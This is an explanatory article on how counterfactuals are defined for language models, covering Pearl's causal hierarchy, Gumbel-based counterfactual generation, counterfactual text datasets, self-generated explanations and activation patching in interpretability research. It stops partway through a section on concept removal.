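# What counts as a counterfactual for a language model, and why definitions disagree

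## What does it mean to ask what a language model would have written?

A counterfactual is a claim about how something would have turned out if something else had been different. For a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, it is a claim about what text the model would have produced if it had been given another prompt or if somebody had altered its inner workings. Researchers want such claims because they help explain a particular output and can expose the side effects of a change to the model. These claims have proved hard to state exactly because a language model picks its words partly at random, and it is not obvious how to treat that randomness in the imagined alternative.

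In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) give an example in which GPT2-XL, a 2019 model from OpenAI, produces a sentence that places the Louvre in Paris. The researchers then use MEMIT, a technique that rewrites a stored fact by making a small change to the model's weights, to move the museum to Rome. One way to see the effect is to run the edited model from the same opening words, but each run gives a different sentence about the Louvre, with no special tie to the original. Asking what the original sentence would have been if the edit had come first is a different question. One original begins "I visited the Louvre as a part of my trip to Paris". The counterfactual the researchers compute for it replaces Paris with Rome, repeats the next sentence word for word, and then diverges.

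### How a model produces text

To see why these are different questions, it helps to know where the randomness enters. A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, called a logit. A function called the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. If $\ell(w)$ is the logit of token $w$, then

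$$p(w \mid \text{text so far}) = \frac{e^{\ell(w)}}{\sum_{v} e^{\ell(v)}},$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so that the probabilities add up to one. A sampler draws one token according to these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the network starts again on the longer text. The loop ends when the sampler draws a special end token. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens, end token included, gives the probability of the whole string, which is why Ravfogel and colleagues can define a language model simply as a probability distribution over strings.

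Users can adjust how random the draw is, usually by changing the temperature, a number that divides the logits before the softmax. As an invented example, suppose only three tokens could follow "The Louvre is in": "Paris" with a logit of 2, "France" with 1 and "Europe" with 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probability of "Paris" rises to about 0.87 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to about 0.51 at a temperature of 2. Many systems also discard unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, while top-p sampling keeps the most probable ones up to a chosen total probability.

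At a temperature of zero, the sampler always takes the most probable token, so the model is, at least approximately, an ordinary function from prompts to outputs. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) points out that nobody disputes what a counterfactual is in that setting. To learn what the model would have answered to another prompt, you give it that prompt. The disagreements start when the temperature is above zero. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that models perform worse when their output is deterministic, so avoiding the disagreements by always keeping the temperature at zero has a drawback.

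Chatzi and colleagues also use a made-up example to show how a simple test can confuse the effect of changing a word with the effect of a new random draw. A user asks a model for its favorite color, and it replies that its favorite color is blue, the color of the sea. To find out what the rest of the reply would have been if the model had picked purple, one could replace "blue" with "purple" and let the model continue from there. In the example, the new continuation drops the remark about the sea, thanks the user for asking and ends with a question for the user. But restarting the model after the original "blue" also produces a thank-you and a question, so a new draw is enough to change the subject, whether or not the color changes. The reply that Chatzi and colleagues are looking for keeps the form of the original and calls purple the color of lavender.

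Fixing the random seed, the number a computer uses to generate a supposedly random sequence, does not solve this. Chatzi and colleagues note that the restarted run has a longer input than the original, so the two runs do not line up token for token. This approach still lacks an account of how the sampler would have behaved, in the same random state, if the probabilities had been different.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

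The standard language for such an account comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who sorts causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactuals (Pearl 2018, *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*). Association is about how likely one thing is given that we observe another, as when a symptom makes a disease more likely. Pearl writes this as $P(y \mid x)$. Intervention is about the results of acting, such as whether my headache will go away if I take an aspirin. This is written $P(y \mid do(x))$, where "do" means that somebody sets $x$ instead of merely observing it. A counterfactual question is about a case that has already happened, such as whether it was the aspirin that stopped my headache. It is written $P(y_x \mid x', y')$, the probability that the outcome would have been $y$ had $X$ been $x$, given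 that $X$ was in fact $x'$ and the outcome was $y'$. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) describes interventional questions as typically forward-looking and counterfactual questions as backward-looking.

A structural equation model, also called a structural causal model, gives a meaning to all three kinds of question at once. It consists of variables, an equation for each of them, and a probability distribution over noise. Each equation has the form

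$$V_i = f_i(PA_i, U_i),$$

where $PA_i$ stands for the variables that directly cause $V_i$ (its "parents") and $U_i$ for the noise. The functions themselves contain no chance. Once the noise has definite values, every other variable has one too. To intervene is to replace one or more of the equations, often with a constant, and to leave the other equations and the distribution of the noise alone.

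*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which questions at the three levels have sharply different answers. In an imaginary population, a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Every resistant patient who takes a certain drug survives, and every non-resistant patient who takes it dies. Without the drug, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. Doctors, who know none of this, prescribe the drug mostly to people with high blood pressure, which only resistant patients have in this population.

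| Level | Question about the drug | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Association | What share of patients survived among those who took it, and among those who did not? | 74% and 32% |
| Intervention | What share would survive if everyone had to take it, and if nobody could? | 25% and 40% |
| Counterfactual | Of the patients who went without it and died, what share would have lived had they taken it? | 2% |

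The drug looks excellent in the survival records only because doctors happen to give it to the people it suits. Giving it to everyone does harm. The gap between 25% and 2% matters more here, since both figures are chances of surviving with the drug. The 25% applies to a patient about whom we know nothing. The 2% applies to a patient who died untreated. That death is evidence about the patient, because hardly anyone who died untreated was resistant, and the drug could not have saved the others. No experiment could measure the 2% directly, because it would have to be run on people who are already dead. Bareinboim and colleagues prove more generally that data from one level are almost always insufficient to answer questions at higher levels.

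Pearl's procedure for computing a counterfactual has three steps, which *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) sets out as an algorithm:

1. Abduction: use what actually happened to update the probabilities of the noise, from $P(u)$ to $P(u \mid e)$, where $e$ is the evidence.
2. Action: change the model by replacing the relevant equation.
3. Prediction: compute the outcome from the changed model and the updated noise.

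For the patients who died untreated, abduction lowers the probability of resistance from 25% to about 2%. Action sets the treatment to "takes the drug". With the drug, a patient survives only if resistant, so prediction gives a survival probability of about 2%. Without the abduction step, the algorithm answers an interventional question, and without the action step, it answers a question of association.

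Abduction, which works backward from results to the noise behind them, tends to be the hard part. *Chaotic and complex dynamics expose the limits of counterfactual reasoning* notes that the updated noise usually has no simple formula and that its components are no longer independent of one another. The procedure also assumes that background conditions are the same in the actual and imagined worlds, so that any difference between the two comes from a change in the causal laws, as *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) observes. Disputes about language models keep returning to this choice of what to hold fixed.

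Two other traditions put the idea differently. Statisticians speak of potential outcomes, a notation that goes back to Jerzy Neyman and Donald Rubin. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), by Feder, Keith and colleagues, gives the example of a forum post that would get $Y(1)$ likes with a female icon beside it and $Y(0)$ likes with a male one. Nobody can observe both numbers for the same post. The philosopher David Lewis ranked possible worlds by their resemblance to the actual one. On his view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, "had C happened, E would have happened" is true, roughly, if E happens in the closest worlds where C does.

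### Back to the Louvre

A language model fits this scheme fairly easily. The variables are the logits and the tokens, the equations are the network's computations together with a rule for picking tokens, and the noise is whatever random input the rule uses. To answer the Louvre question, abduction finds noise that would have led the original model to the sentence about Paris, action swaps in the edited weights, and prediction generates the text again with that noise. The same noise yields the same tokens as long as the edit doesn't change the logits, so the two texts can first differ only where it does. After that, the new token is part of the input to every later step, and the texts can differ further for reasons that have little to do with Rome.

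Running the edited model from scratch follows the same procedure but skips abduction, so it is an intervention in Pearl's classification. This is why Ravfogel and colleagues hold that we cannot use such a run to determine what a given sentence would have been.

The difficulty of abduction, which means inferring the random noise behind the original text, depends on whether that noise was recorded. Chatzi and colleagues store the state of the random number generator while the model produces the original text, so they can replay the noise exactly and get one counterfactual. Ravfogel and colleagues start from the text alone. Many settings of the noise could have produced it, so they sample from those settings, and a single original can have several counterfactuals.

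Someone has to specify the rule by which noise picks a token, because the softmax gives only the probabilities and many rules reproduce them. Ravfogel and colleagues stress that two structural equation models can predict the same result for every intervention and still give different counterfactuals. Like Chatzi and colleagues, they add noise from the Gumbel distribution to each logit. They defend this rule as a choice with good precedents, not as the only possible one.

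### What researchers call a counterfactual

Language model researchers use the word "counterfactual" much more freely than Pearl does, often to mean a rewritten input. Feder and colleagues imagine a classifier that predicts a diagnosis from doctors' notes. Hospitals differ in how their staff write, so one may ask how a note would have read if it had come from another hospital, with the diagnosis unchanged, and what the classifier would then have predicted. The counterfactual here is a new text to give the classifier, and the question of random draws need not come up.

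People who study the internals of networks usually use "counterfactual" to mean a changed activation. An activation is a value that some component computes on the way to the network's output. A researcher might run a model on "The managers", copy one component's activation, insert it into a run on "The manager", and measure how far the model shifts from "is" toward "are". *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) counts as counterfactual any activation that a component would not naturally take on the given input. Some researchers use the term only for inputs with a different correct answer, which Mueller finds too narrow because setting a neuron to zero or to its average can also change the model's behavior. According to the survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), interpretability researchers who call a method "causal" generally mean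 that it makes counterfactual interventions on a model or its inputs.

Many people would also call the output of an edited model, such as the Rome version of GPT2-XL run from scratch, counterfactual. Ravfogel and colleagues complain that the literature uses Pearl's terms casually. But Beckers defends the fresh run as a perfectly good counterfactual when the prompt changes, and leaves changes to the model's parameters for later work.

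Finally, the counterfactual can mean the string regenerated with the same noise. Ravfogel and colleagues regard this as the true counterfactual, and Chatzi and colleagues independently developed much the same idea. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies it to student writing, recovering noise that could have produced a text and reusing that noise with a modified prompt. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) asks how an agent built on a language model would have acted if its user had prompted it differently. In that case the agent's own noise is recorded, but a neural network has to estimate the unrecorded noise in its environment.

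The counterfactuals in tests of "counterfactual reasoning" are about a story or the world, not about the model. In these tests, the model answers what-if questions, and people supply the correct answers.

Ravfogel and colleagues, in a 2025 paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, write that counterfactuality "remains challenging to rigorously define", which is unsurprising given this variety. They cite Feder and colleagues, Mueller, and Mueller and colleagues in support, but the first two address different problems. Feder and colleagues ask which text counts as the counterfactual when one fact behind a text changes and the rest should stay the same. Mueller can readily specify the changed activation, and asks what counterfactual tests can reveal about causes.

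## What would a text have said if one fact about it had been different?

Feder and colleagues imagine a diagnostic classifier that does well on notes from the hospitals that supplied its training data and worse on notes from elsewhere. The classifier gives a lot of weight to formatting markers. A hospital that sees many cases of the disease may also open every note with the same boilerplate. The boilerplate then predicts the disease in the training data, although it has nothing to do with anyone's health.

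Feder and colleagues write $X$ for the note, $Y$ for the true diagnosis and $Z$ for the hospital. The diagnosis and the hospital both influence the note. $X(z)$ is the counterfactual note, with the hospital set to $z$ and the diagnosis unchanged, and $f(X(z))$ is the classifier's prediction from it. Ideally the prediction would be the same for every $z$.

Once we have $X(z)$, we can get $f(X(z))$ just by running the classifier on it. But nobody has seen the note that the same patient would have had at another hospital.

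### Three assumptions, and what text does to them

Statisticians often estimate averages instead of individual counterfactuals. Feder and colleagues illustrate this with their forum posts, where $T$ is the icon beside a post (1 for female, 0 for male) and $Y$ now stands for the number of likes. The average effect of the icon is $\mathbb{E}[Y(1) - Y(0)]$. Estimating it from observed posts requires three assumptions.

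Ignorability means that the icon is statistically independent of the likes a post would get under either icon: $T \perp Y(a)$ for $a = 0$ and $a = 1$. It fails if, say, the male icon is the default, only experienced users change it, and experienced users write more popular posts. A weaker version, conditional ignorability, requires independence only among posts that share the same observed background features $X$, such as the author's experience. Positivity means that every kind of post has some chance of carrying either icon: $0 < \Pr(T=1 \mid X=x) < 1$. Consistency means that a post that actually has icon $a$ gets $Y(a)$ likes. It fails if the icon comes in red and blue versions with different effects and nobody recorded the color, or if one post's icon affects another post's likes.

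With conditional ignorability and the other two,

$$\mathbb{E}[Y(a)] = \mathbb{E}_X\big[\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X, T = a]\big],$$

and everything on the right is observable. In words, one compares posts with others of the same kind and then averages over the kinds. Choosing each icon by a coin flip guarantees ignorability and positivity, but not consistency.

Text makes all three harder to satisfy. The topic of a post may affect both the icon and the likes, and the topic has to be inferred from the words. An analyst who extracts topics automatically has to assume that the extraction caught every relevant aspect of the text, which no test can confirm. The problem is harder when the cause being studied is itself a feature of the text. If posts that say "you" draw more complaints, the reason may be that they are also less polite, so the analyst has to separate the effect of the word from the effect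 of politeness.

A fuller description of each post would help with that, but it makes positivity worse. Some phrases all but reveal which icon the author chose, so posts that contain them have no counterparts with a different icon. Consistency can fail when the outcome measure is built from all the posts. Suppose moderators suspend some users for a day and others for a week, then use a clustering algorithm to sort later posts into toxic and non-toxic. The clusters depend on all the posts, so one user's measured toxicity depends on how long everyone else was suspended. The remedy is to develop the measure on one part of the data and estimate the effect on another.

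Even when all three assumptions hold, the formula gives only an average number of likes, not a text. To get $X(z)$ for a particular note or review, somebody has to write it, and the writer needs to know which parts to keep unchanged.

### What counts as "everything else"

Feder and colleagues offer two cases in which "keep everything else the same" stops being a usable instruction. One is to turn a book review into a restaurant review. Even a fluent writer would struggle, because it is unclear what the rest of the review is once the book has gone. (Does a slow plot become slow service?)

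Another example is changing a complaint about Congress from US to UK English. "Colors" clearly becomes "colours", but whether "Congress" becomes "Parliament" depends on what the author's location affects. If it affects only spelling, the author would still have complained about Congress, but with British spelling. If it also affects which politics people follow, the author would have complained about Parliament, and quite possibly about a different bill. Each answer is right under a different causal model of the text, and we can't tell from the original text which model is true. So the question has no definite answer until somebody specifies which features of the text depend on the changed fact.

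Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, specify all of it, by inventing the world that their texts describe. In one of their three datasets, nurses answer interview questions, and a model has to predict whether a nurse will experience violence at work. An equation sets the nurse's department:

$$D = \min(3, \max(0, \mathrm{round}(0.5\,G + 0.4\,R + 0.4 + \varepsilon_D))),$$

where $G$ is 0 for a woman and 1 for a man, $R$ is a numerical code for race and $\varepsilon_D$ is noise. Take a white woman ($R = 2$) whose noise happens to be 0.2. The sum is 1.4, which rounds to 1, the code for intensive care. If she had been a man, with the same noise, the sum would have been 1.9, which rounds to 2, the code for psychiatry. The counterfactual interview therefore isn't the original with the pronouns changed, since the nurse now works on another ward and has different things to say.

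OpenAI's GPT-4o writes both interviews from the resulting facts, using the same question template and invented personal details. It runs at temperature zero, because ordinary sampling would add noise that Toker and colleagues don't record. They mention as an alternative the methods of Chatzi and Ravfogel, which control that noise. They also asked people to rate how likely a pair of texts was to come from the same person in parallel worlds, and the average score was 4.44 out of 5.

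Nobody can write such equations for real text, and Feder and colleagues don't expect full causal models of it. An author's intentions shape the words and usually the label too, so unobserved common causes are probably everywhere. They expect partial models instead. Some would be top-down, linking a text to facts about it such as its author or the hospital. Others would be bottom-up, built from small regularities. For example, "San Francisco" has a single cause, so its two words should change together. They leave open how to use a partial model safely. Toker and colleagues respond to the charge of artificiality by saying that they are testing explanations of a model's behavior, which should be accurate whether the model learned real causes or invented ones.

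### Can race be the fact that changes?

Several facts in these datasets are about social identity, and scholars disagree about whether it makes sense to change them. The statistician Paul Holland coined the slogan "no causation without manipulation" in 1986. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) explains that, on this view, only things that one could in principle change have well-defined effects, which rules out race and gender.

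One reply is to change something narrower than race. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) interprets experiments that randomize the names on job applications as interventions on one aspect of race, namely how others perceive it. Critics object that perceived race leaves out most of what race is. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* also describes a proposal by the philosopher Naftali Weinberger to manipulate signals (variables that reliably track race) without changing race itself.

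According to *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2023), the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann can accept that analysts must manipulate race to study discrimination, but she objects to how they do it. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) summarizes her as arguing that counterfactuals reduce race to outward signs such as skin color. It also reports doubts about whether a social category can be a variable in a causal graph, since the method assumes that one can change a variable and leave the other causal mechanisms intact. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* responds by letting a person's other attributes change along with race, much as the nurse's department changed with gender.

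Whether an edited text is enough depends largely on the claim it is meant to support. Swapping the name on a résumé shows how a model reacts to the name, and that result holds under any account of what race is. But the swap doesn't produce the résumé the applicant would have written after a life as a member of another race, perhaps with a different school and different jobs. Feder and colleagues note the dispute and mention a proposal to require only that predictions ignore observable proxies such as names.

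### Editing by hand, by word list and by machine

In practice researchers obtain counterfactual texts by paying people to edit, by swapping words from a list or by having a program rewrite the text. (Others leave the text alone and change the network's internal representation of it.)

Human edits are usually fluent and accurate, but they cost more, and they leave decisions like the one about "congress" to each editor's intuition. They can also create new giveaways. Feder and colleagues imagine asking annotators to rewrite pairs of sentences without negation, because "not" had been giving away which pairs contradict each other. The annotators may then use another stock device that gives away the same thing.

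Word lists work well for small, closed sets such as pronouns. For other words, they can't guarantee fluent text or cover every case, they transfer poorly between languages, and an incomplete list can leave behind a new misleading pattern. Automated rewriting could provide both fluency and coverage, but the programs generally have no model of what caused what in the text. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes its language model's rewrites as approximations of the ideal counterfactual answer, which it defines as the answer that would have appeared if one attribute had changed and all the background factors behind the actual answer had stayed the same. It calls generating such ideal answers intractable.

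Much of the interest in these methods comes from counterfactual data augmentation, which adds the edited texts to a model's training data. If the edit changes something irrelevant to the label, the training objective can also penalize the difference between the model's predictions for the original and edited texts, $|f(X(z)) - f(X(\tilde z))|$. If the edit changes the correct label, the model can fit both labels only by using what differs between the two versions.

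The benefits are uneven. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that adding human-edited sentence pairs to the training data helped, but no more than adding a similar number of ordinary examples, and sometimes made models less robust to deliberately difficult cases. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) found that training on automatic rewrites, which could depart further from the original, worked better than training on crowdsourced edits for most data from outside the training domain. The crowdsourced edits worked better when the test consisted of human-written counterfactuals. Training results are weak evidence about which text is the right counterfactual, since training on a wrong one can still improve a model.

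### The restaurant reviews

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) is the main attempt to collect human-written counterfactuals for testing rather than training. It started with 2,299 reviews of 1,084 restaurants from the booking site OpenTable. Crowdworkers edited each review to make its opinion of the food, service, ambiance or noise positive or negative, or to remove that opinion, while keeping everything else constant. This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals.

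In a simplified example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter", and the overall rating drops from four stars to two. Five other workers labeled each aspect of every text, and five gave it a star rating. For 99% of the edits, a majority agreed that the edited aspect had the intended value. Many edits were far from minimal. On a scale where 0 means no change and 1 a complete rewrite, the distances between original and edit cluster around 0.28 and 0.77.

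For a model $f$, the effect of the change on one review is $f(x') - f(x)$, where $x$ is the original and $x'$ the edit. Averaged over pairs, changing the food from bad to good raised human ratings by 1.84 stars and the ratings of a classifier based on BERT, a Google language model from 2018, by 1.90. Changing the ambiance from bad to good raised human ratings by 0.93 stars and the classifier's by 1.27.

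Abraham and colleagues used the pairs to grade methods meant to estimate such effects without seeing the edited text. A crude baseline did very well. It picks another real review with the right combination of opinions, whoever wrote it, and uses that as the counterfactual. Only two of the more elaborate methods came first or tied for first on any measure.

The 99% figure shows that the workers changed what they meant to change, but not that the diner would have written the edited review. A diner who had a terrible lobster might also have been harsher about the waiter, or not mentioned the decor. An edit that removes all mention of the food changes what the diner chose to report, not how good the food was. Toker and colleagues add that the reviews are short and simple, that a causal graph with four concepts is very simple, and that the edits are only a proxy for the effects of an actual intervention.

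Results on their own benchmark give this last point some support. Earlier work had found that counterfactuals written by language models gave the best explanations on the restaurant reviews, but they did poorly on the LIBERTy datasets. Toker and colleagues checked how often each method correctly judged which of two changes would shift a model's prediction more. Rewrites by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.49, close to chance, while the best method, which looks for similar texts in a pool of existing ones, scored 0.74. They argue that the results differ because people and language models edit alike, so the restaurant benchmark rewards imitation of human editing. That is plausible, but Gemini was also at a disadvantage because it was given no data from the invented world, so it couldn't account for the fact that, for instance, men there tend to end up on other wards.

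### When a language model writes the counterfactual

Much recent work instead starts from a different output and looks for an input that would have produced it, such as the blood pressure at which a model would have called a patient low-risk. If the model has to find that input itself, researchers call the result a self-generated counterfactual explanation. The prompt can be as simple as the one in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024), which asks the model to reverse a paragraph's sentiment with as few edits as possible.

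Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tested seven open models with up to 70 billion parameters on six datasets. A model first gives an answer $f(x)$, then revises the input to try to change its answer to a chosen target, and then answers the revised input. Validity is the share of revisions that lead to the target answer. The size of the change is the edit distance between the original and revised texts as a percentage of the longer text's length, and is measured only for valid revisions.

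On movie reviews, six of the seven models had validity above 80%, but their valid revisions changed between 42% and 76% of the text. On school math problems, validity ranged from 0% to 13%. In one case, Llama 3.1 70B had correctly answered 16 on a problem about a box of sweets, and had to revise the problem so that its answer became 25. It changed an initial weight from 2 pounds to 3, which makes the correct answer 22. When given the revised problem, it answered 26.

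These figures come from asking the model in a new conversation. When the earlier conversation stays in context, one Mistral model's validity on the math problems rises from 0% to 86%. The problem is the same in both cases, so the earlier request must be influencing the answer. The test in a new conversation is therefore the better guide to what the model would have done.

Edit distance shows how much a model changed, but not how much it needed to change. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, solved this by using inputs simple enough to list in full. One of their tasks is to predict from area, bedrooms, bathrooms and floors whether a house costs more than $1.5 million. They ran each model on all 1,600 combinations, so they knew the nearest house that would really have changed its answer. They define excess distance as

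$$d(z, z') - d(z, z_M),$$

where $z$ is the original house, $z'$ the model's proposal and $z_M$ the nearest house that works. The scale runs from 0 to 1, with 1 as the largest distance in the dataset.

When OpenAI's o3 was asked simply for a counterfactual, it always gave a valid one, but on house prices it overshot the minimum change by 0.42 on average. When it had to make a cheap house expensive, it proposed the biggest house in the dataset 46% of the time. When it was asked for the smallest change, it succeeded only about 40% of the time, but its successful answers came within 0.01 of the minimum. Across seven models and three tasks, an average of 2.9% of proposals hit the exact minimum when the prompt asked simply for a counterfactual, and 14.9% did when it asked for the smallest change. Newer models have overtaken all seven, so the scores may be out of date even if the way of measuring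 isn't.

Two papers from 2026 use similar measures. *iFlip* counts how often the predicted label changes, compares numerical representations of the two texts to measure how close they are in meaning, and measures fluency by GPT-2's perplexity, which is how poorly that model predicts the text. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* also counts changed labels, and treats a change as more informative if the wording stays nearly the same, because it then shows where the model's prediction switches from one label to another.

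A text can score perfectly on all of this without being $X(z)$. Validity depends on the model under test, not on whether anyone would have written the text. Smallness is a poor proxy for keeping everything else the same when the changed fact has consequences. For example, the smallest edit to the nurse's interview leaves her in intensive care, even if the changed fact would have altered that.

### Useful without being the true counterfactual

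Many tests don't need the true counterfactual, however. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call a predictor counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$$

for all values $z$ and $z'$, except in cases with probability zero. They treat common stress tests, such as changing "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" and checking that the predicted sentiment stays put, as ways of producing particular pairs of this kind. If the prediction moves, the tester has found a fault. It hardly matters whether this reviewer would have chosen those exact words about an Indian restaurant, as long as the correct answer is the same for both versions. Passing proves much less, since the next pair might fail.

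Veitch and colleagues also show how to look for invariance without counterfactual texts. In the hospital example, the diagnosis influences the text, so any invariant classifier must satisfy $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$. That is, among patients with the same diagnosis, the prediction is independent of the hospital. Where the text influences the label, as when readers vote on whether a product review was helpful, the condition is instead $f(X) \perp Z$ if $Z$ and the label share a common cause and the way the data were selected doesn't also link them. Researchers can check either condition, or penalize violations during training, using ordinary data that include $Z$.

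Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee invariance. A change of hospital could raise the predicted risk for some patients and lower it for others while the overall distribution stayed the same. Veitch and colleagues therefore tested the penalties on edited text. In one experiment, they attached a meaningless marker to "the" and "a" in Amazon reviews according to a random draw, so they knew the exact counterfactual of every review. With the penalty that fitted the causal structure, switching the marker changed as few as 1.4% of predicted labels. With the other penalty, the lowest figure was 2.8%, and reaching it reduced accuracy. In another experiment, they swapped positive and negative adjectives, a much rougher edit. The fitting penalty again made predictions steadier, while the wrong one made them less steady in one dataset. So this approach still needs a causal model, but only a small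 one covering the direction of influence between text and label and the source of any misleading association.

When a test relies on rewrites, their flaws can sometimes cancel out. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much a single attribute of a chatbot's answer affects its score from a reward model, which grades answers during training. When GPT-4o rewrites an answer to change one attribute, it tends to correct typos as well. *RATE* therefore rewrites the answer twice, first to change the attribute and then to change it back, and compares the two rewrites with each other.

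In a test, Reber and colleagues added typos only to movie reviews that begin with a vowel, a property that shouldn't affect the score. One such review scored −7.6. Rewritten to begin with a consonant, it scored −5.6, an apparent two-point penalty for vowels. Rewritten again to begin with a vowel, it still scored −5.6, because rewriting had corrected the typos that caused the difference. Reber and colleagues prove that the average of such comparisons between two rewrites is correct under two assumptions: the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score adds to that of everything else. They concede that the quality of a counterfactual text has no ground truth, so whether a rewrite is good enough to use is a matter of judgment.

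## Does changing a network's activations show what would have happened?

Researchers with access to a network's internals can change an activation instead of the text. They pick a component, overwrite the number it computed, and run the rest of the network from there. They then don't have to decide how to edit the text, such as whether a slow plot should become slow service.

A forward pass, one trip through the network from the input tokens to the logits, also has none of the randomness that complicates sampled text. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) treats it as a deterministic structural causal model whose only outside input is the prompt. The prompt and the weights fix every activation, so there is no hidden noise for abduction to infer. If someone overwrites one activation, the later layers turn the new value into one definite set of logits, and running the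 network shows what they are. Chance enters only if someone then samples text from those logits.

A claim such as "if this neuron had been at 3 instead of 5, the logit of 'are' would have been 4.2" is therefore either true or false. People can still dispute whether it made sense to set the neuron to 3, or to change a single neuron at all. They also dispute what the result shows about how the network works when nobody intervenes.

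### From "manager" to "managers"

Most of these experiments are ablations or patches. An ablation replaces a component's activation with an uninformative value, such as zero or an average. Activation patching replaces it with the value that the component takes on a different input. In full, the "manager" and "managers" experiment from Mueller goes like this:

1. Run the network on "The managers" and store the activation of one component, say a neuron in a middle layer.
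2. Run it on "The manager" and record how far the logit of "is" exceeds the logit of "are".
3. Run it on "The manager" again, but overwrite the neuron's activation with the stored one. Everything before the neuron stays the same, and the network recomputes everything that depends on it.
4. Compare the logit differences from steps 2 and 3.

The change is the indirect effect, so called because it measures influence that passes through the component. Mueller and colleagues write it as

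$$\mathrm{IE} = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid do(z = z_2)),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $m$ is the logit difference, $z$ is the component, $z_1$ is its natural value and $z_2$ is the replacement. Suppose that $m$ is 3 on "The manager" and −3 on "The managers" (these numbers are invented). If the patch lowers $m$ from 3 to 0.5, the indirect effect is 2.5, compared with a gap of 6 between the two prompts. Researchers repeat this for many components, keep those with large effects and link them into a circuit, a part of the network that they take to perform the task.

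### Which part to change

The steps above assume that a neuron is a good thing to change. Mueller and colleagues devote much of their survey to the choice of what to change. A network has few layers, so it is easy to test all of them, but each layer carries so many kinds of information that a large effect explains little. Neurons are much smaller units, and one can still test them one by one. But a single neuron may respond to capitalized words, animal names and one-digit numbers, which makes it unclear which "what if" the experiment has tested. Attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, are fewer than neurons but usually do several jobs too. Testing groups of neurons quickly becomes impractical, since $n$ neurons form $2^n$ groups.

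Many concepts don't line up with neurons anyway. Researchers then look for a direction, which is a weighted sum of activations:

$$d = \alpha a_i + \beta a_j + \dots + b.$$

Changing a direction means moving several neurons together in fixed proportions, set by the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$. These weights aren't part of the network, so a researcher has to fit them with a separate program, and the result may reflect quirks of the fitting. There are also infinitely many directions, so nobody can test them all. Some concepts don't fit on a single direction. For example, language models can represent the days of the week as points around a circle.

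### Values the network would never produce

Circles are also a problem for ablation. The simplest option is to set an activation to zero, but Nanda points out in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* that a component's activation might always be between 100 and 102. Later layers may rely on it as a constant, so a sudden zero could ruin the network's performance on every task, including tasks unrelated to the component. Using the component's average activation avoids this. But suppose the activations of two neurons, plotted as a pair, always fall on a circle. Their average is the center, which isn't on the circle, so later layers receive a pair of values that no input produces. If points on the circle represent the days of the week, the center doesn't represent any day.

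Copying both activations from another input keeps the pair on the circle, but its combination with the rest of the network can still be unnatural. In the agreement example, one neuron has its "managers" value while others still have their "manager" values, and perhaps no sentence produces that mixture.

Ahmad and colleagues offer a way to see how much the replacement matters. They take a pair of prompts, such as a true statement and a false one that differ in a single detail, and place every possible value of a neuron on one scale:

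$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta,$$

where $m$ is now the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the two prompts and $\Delta$ is the second activation minus the first. They call $\lambda$ the dose. At $\lambda = 1$ the neuron keeps its original value, at $0$ it sits at the midpoint, and at $-1$ it has the value from the other prompt. Say the neuron is at 10 on the true statement and at 6 on the false one, and its average over a large dataset is 7. Replacing 10 with the average gives a dose of −0.5. Replacing it with zero gives a dose of −4, which is four times as far beyond the midpoint as the false statement itself would take it. Both experiments count as ablating the neuron, but they answer different counterfactual questions.

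### Removing a concept

Sometimes the question is what the network would do without any information about a concept. No rewritten prompt can supply that, since a manager in a sentence is either singular or plural. In *Null It Out* (2020), Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues therefore remove the concept from the activations by a method called iterative null-space projection. They train a linear classifier to read the concept off the activation vector $h$. If $w$ is the classifier's weight vector, they subtract the part of $h$ that lies along it:

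$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w.$$

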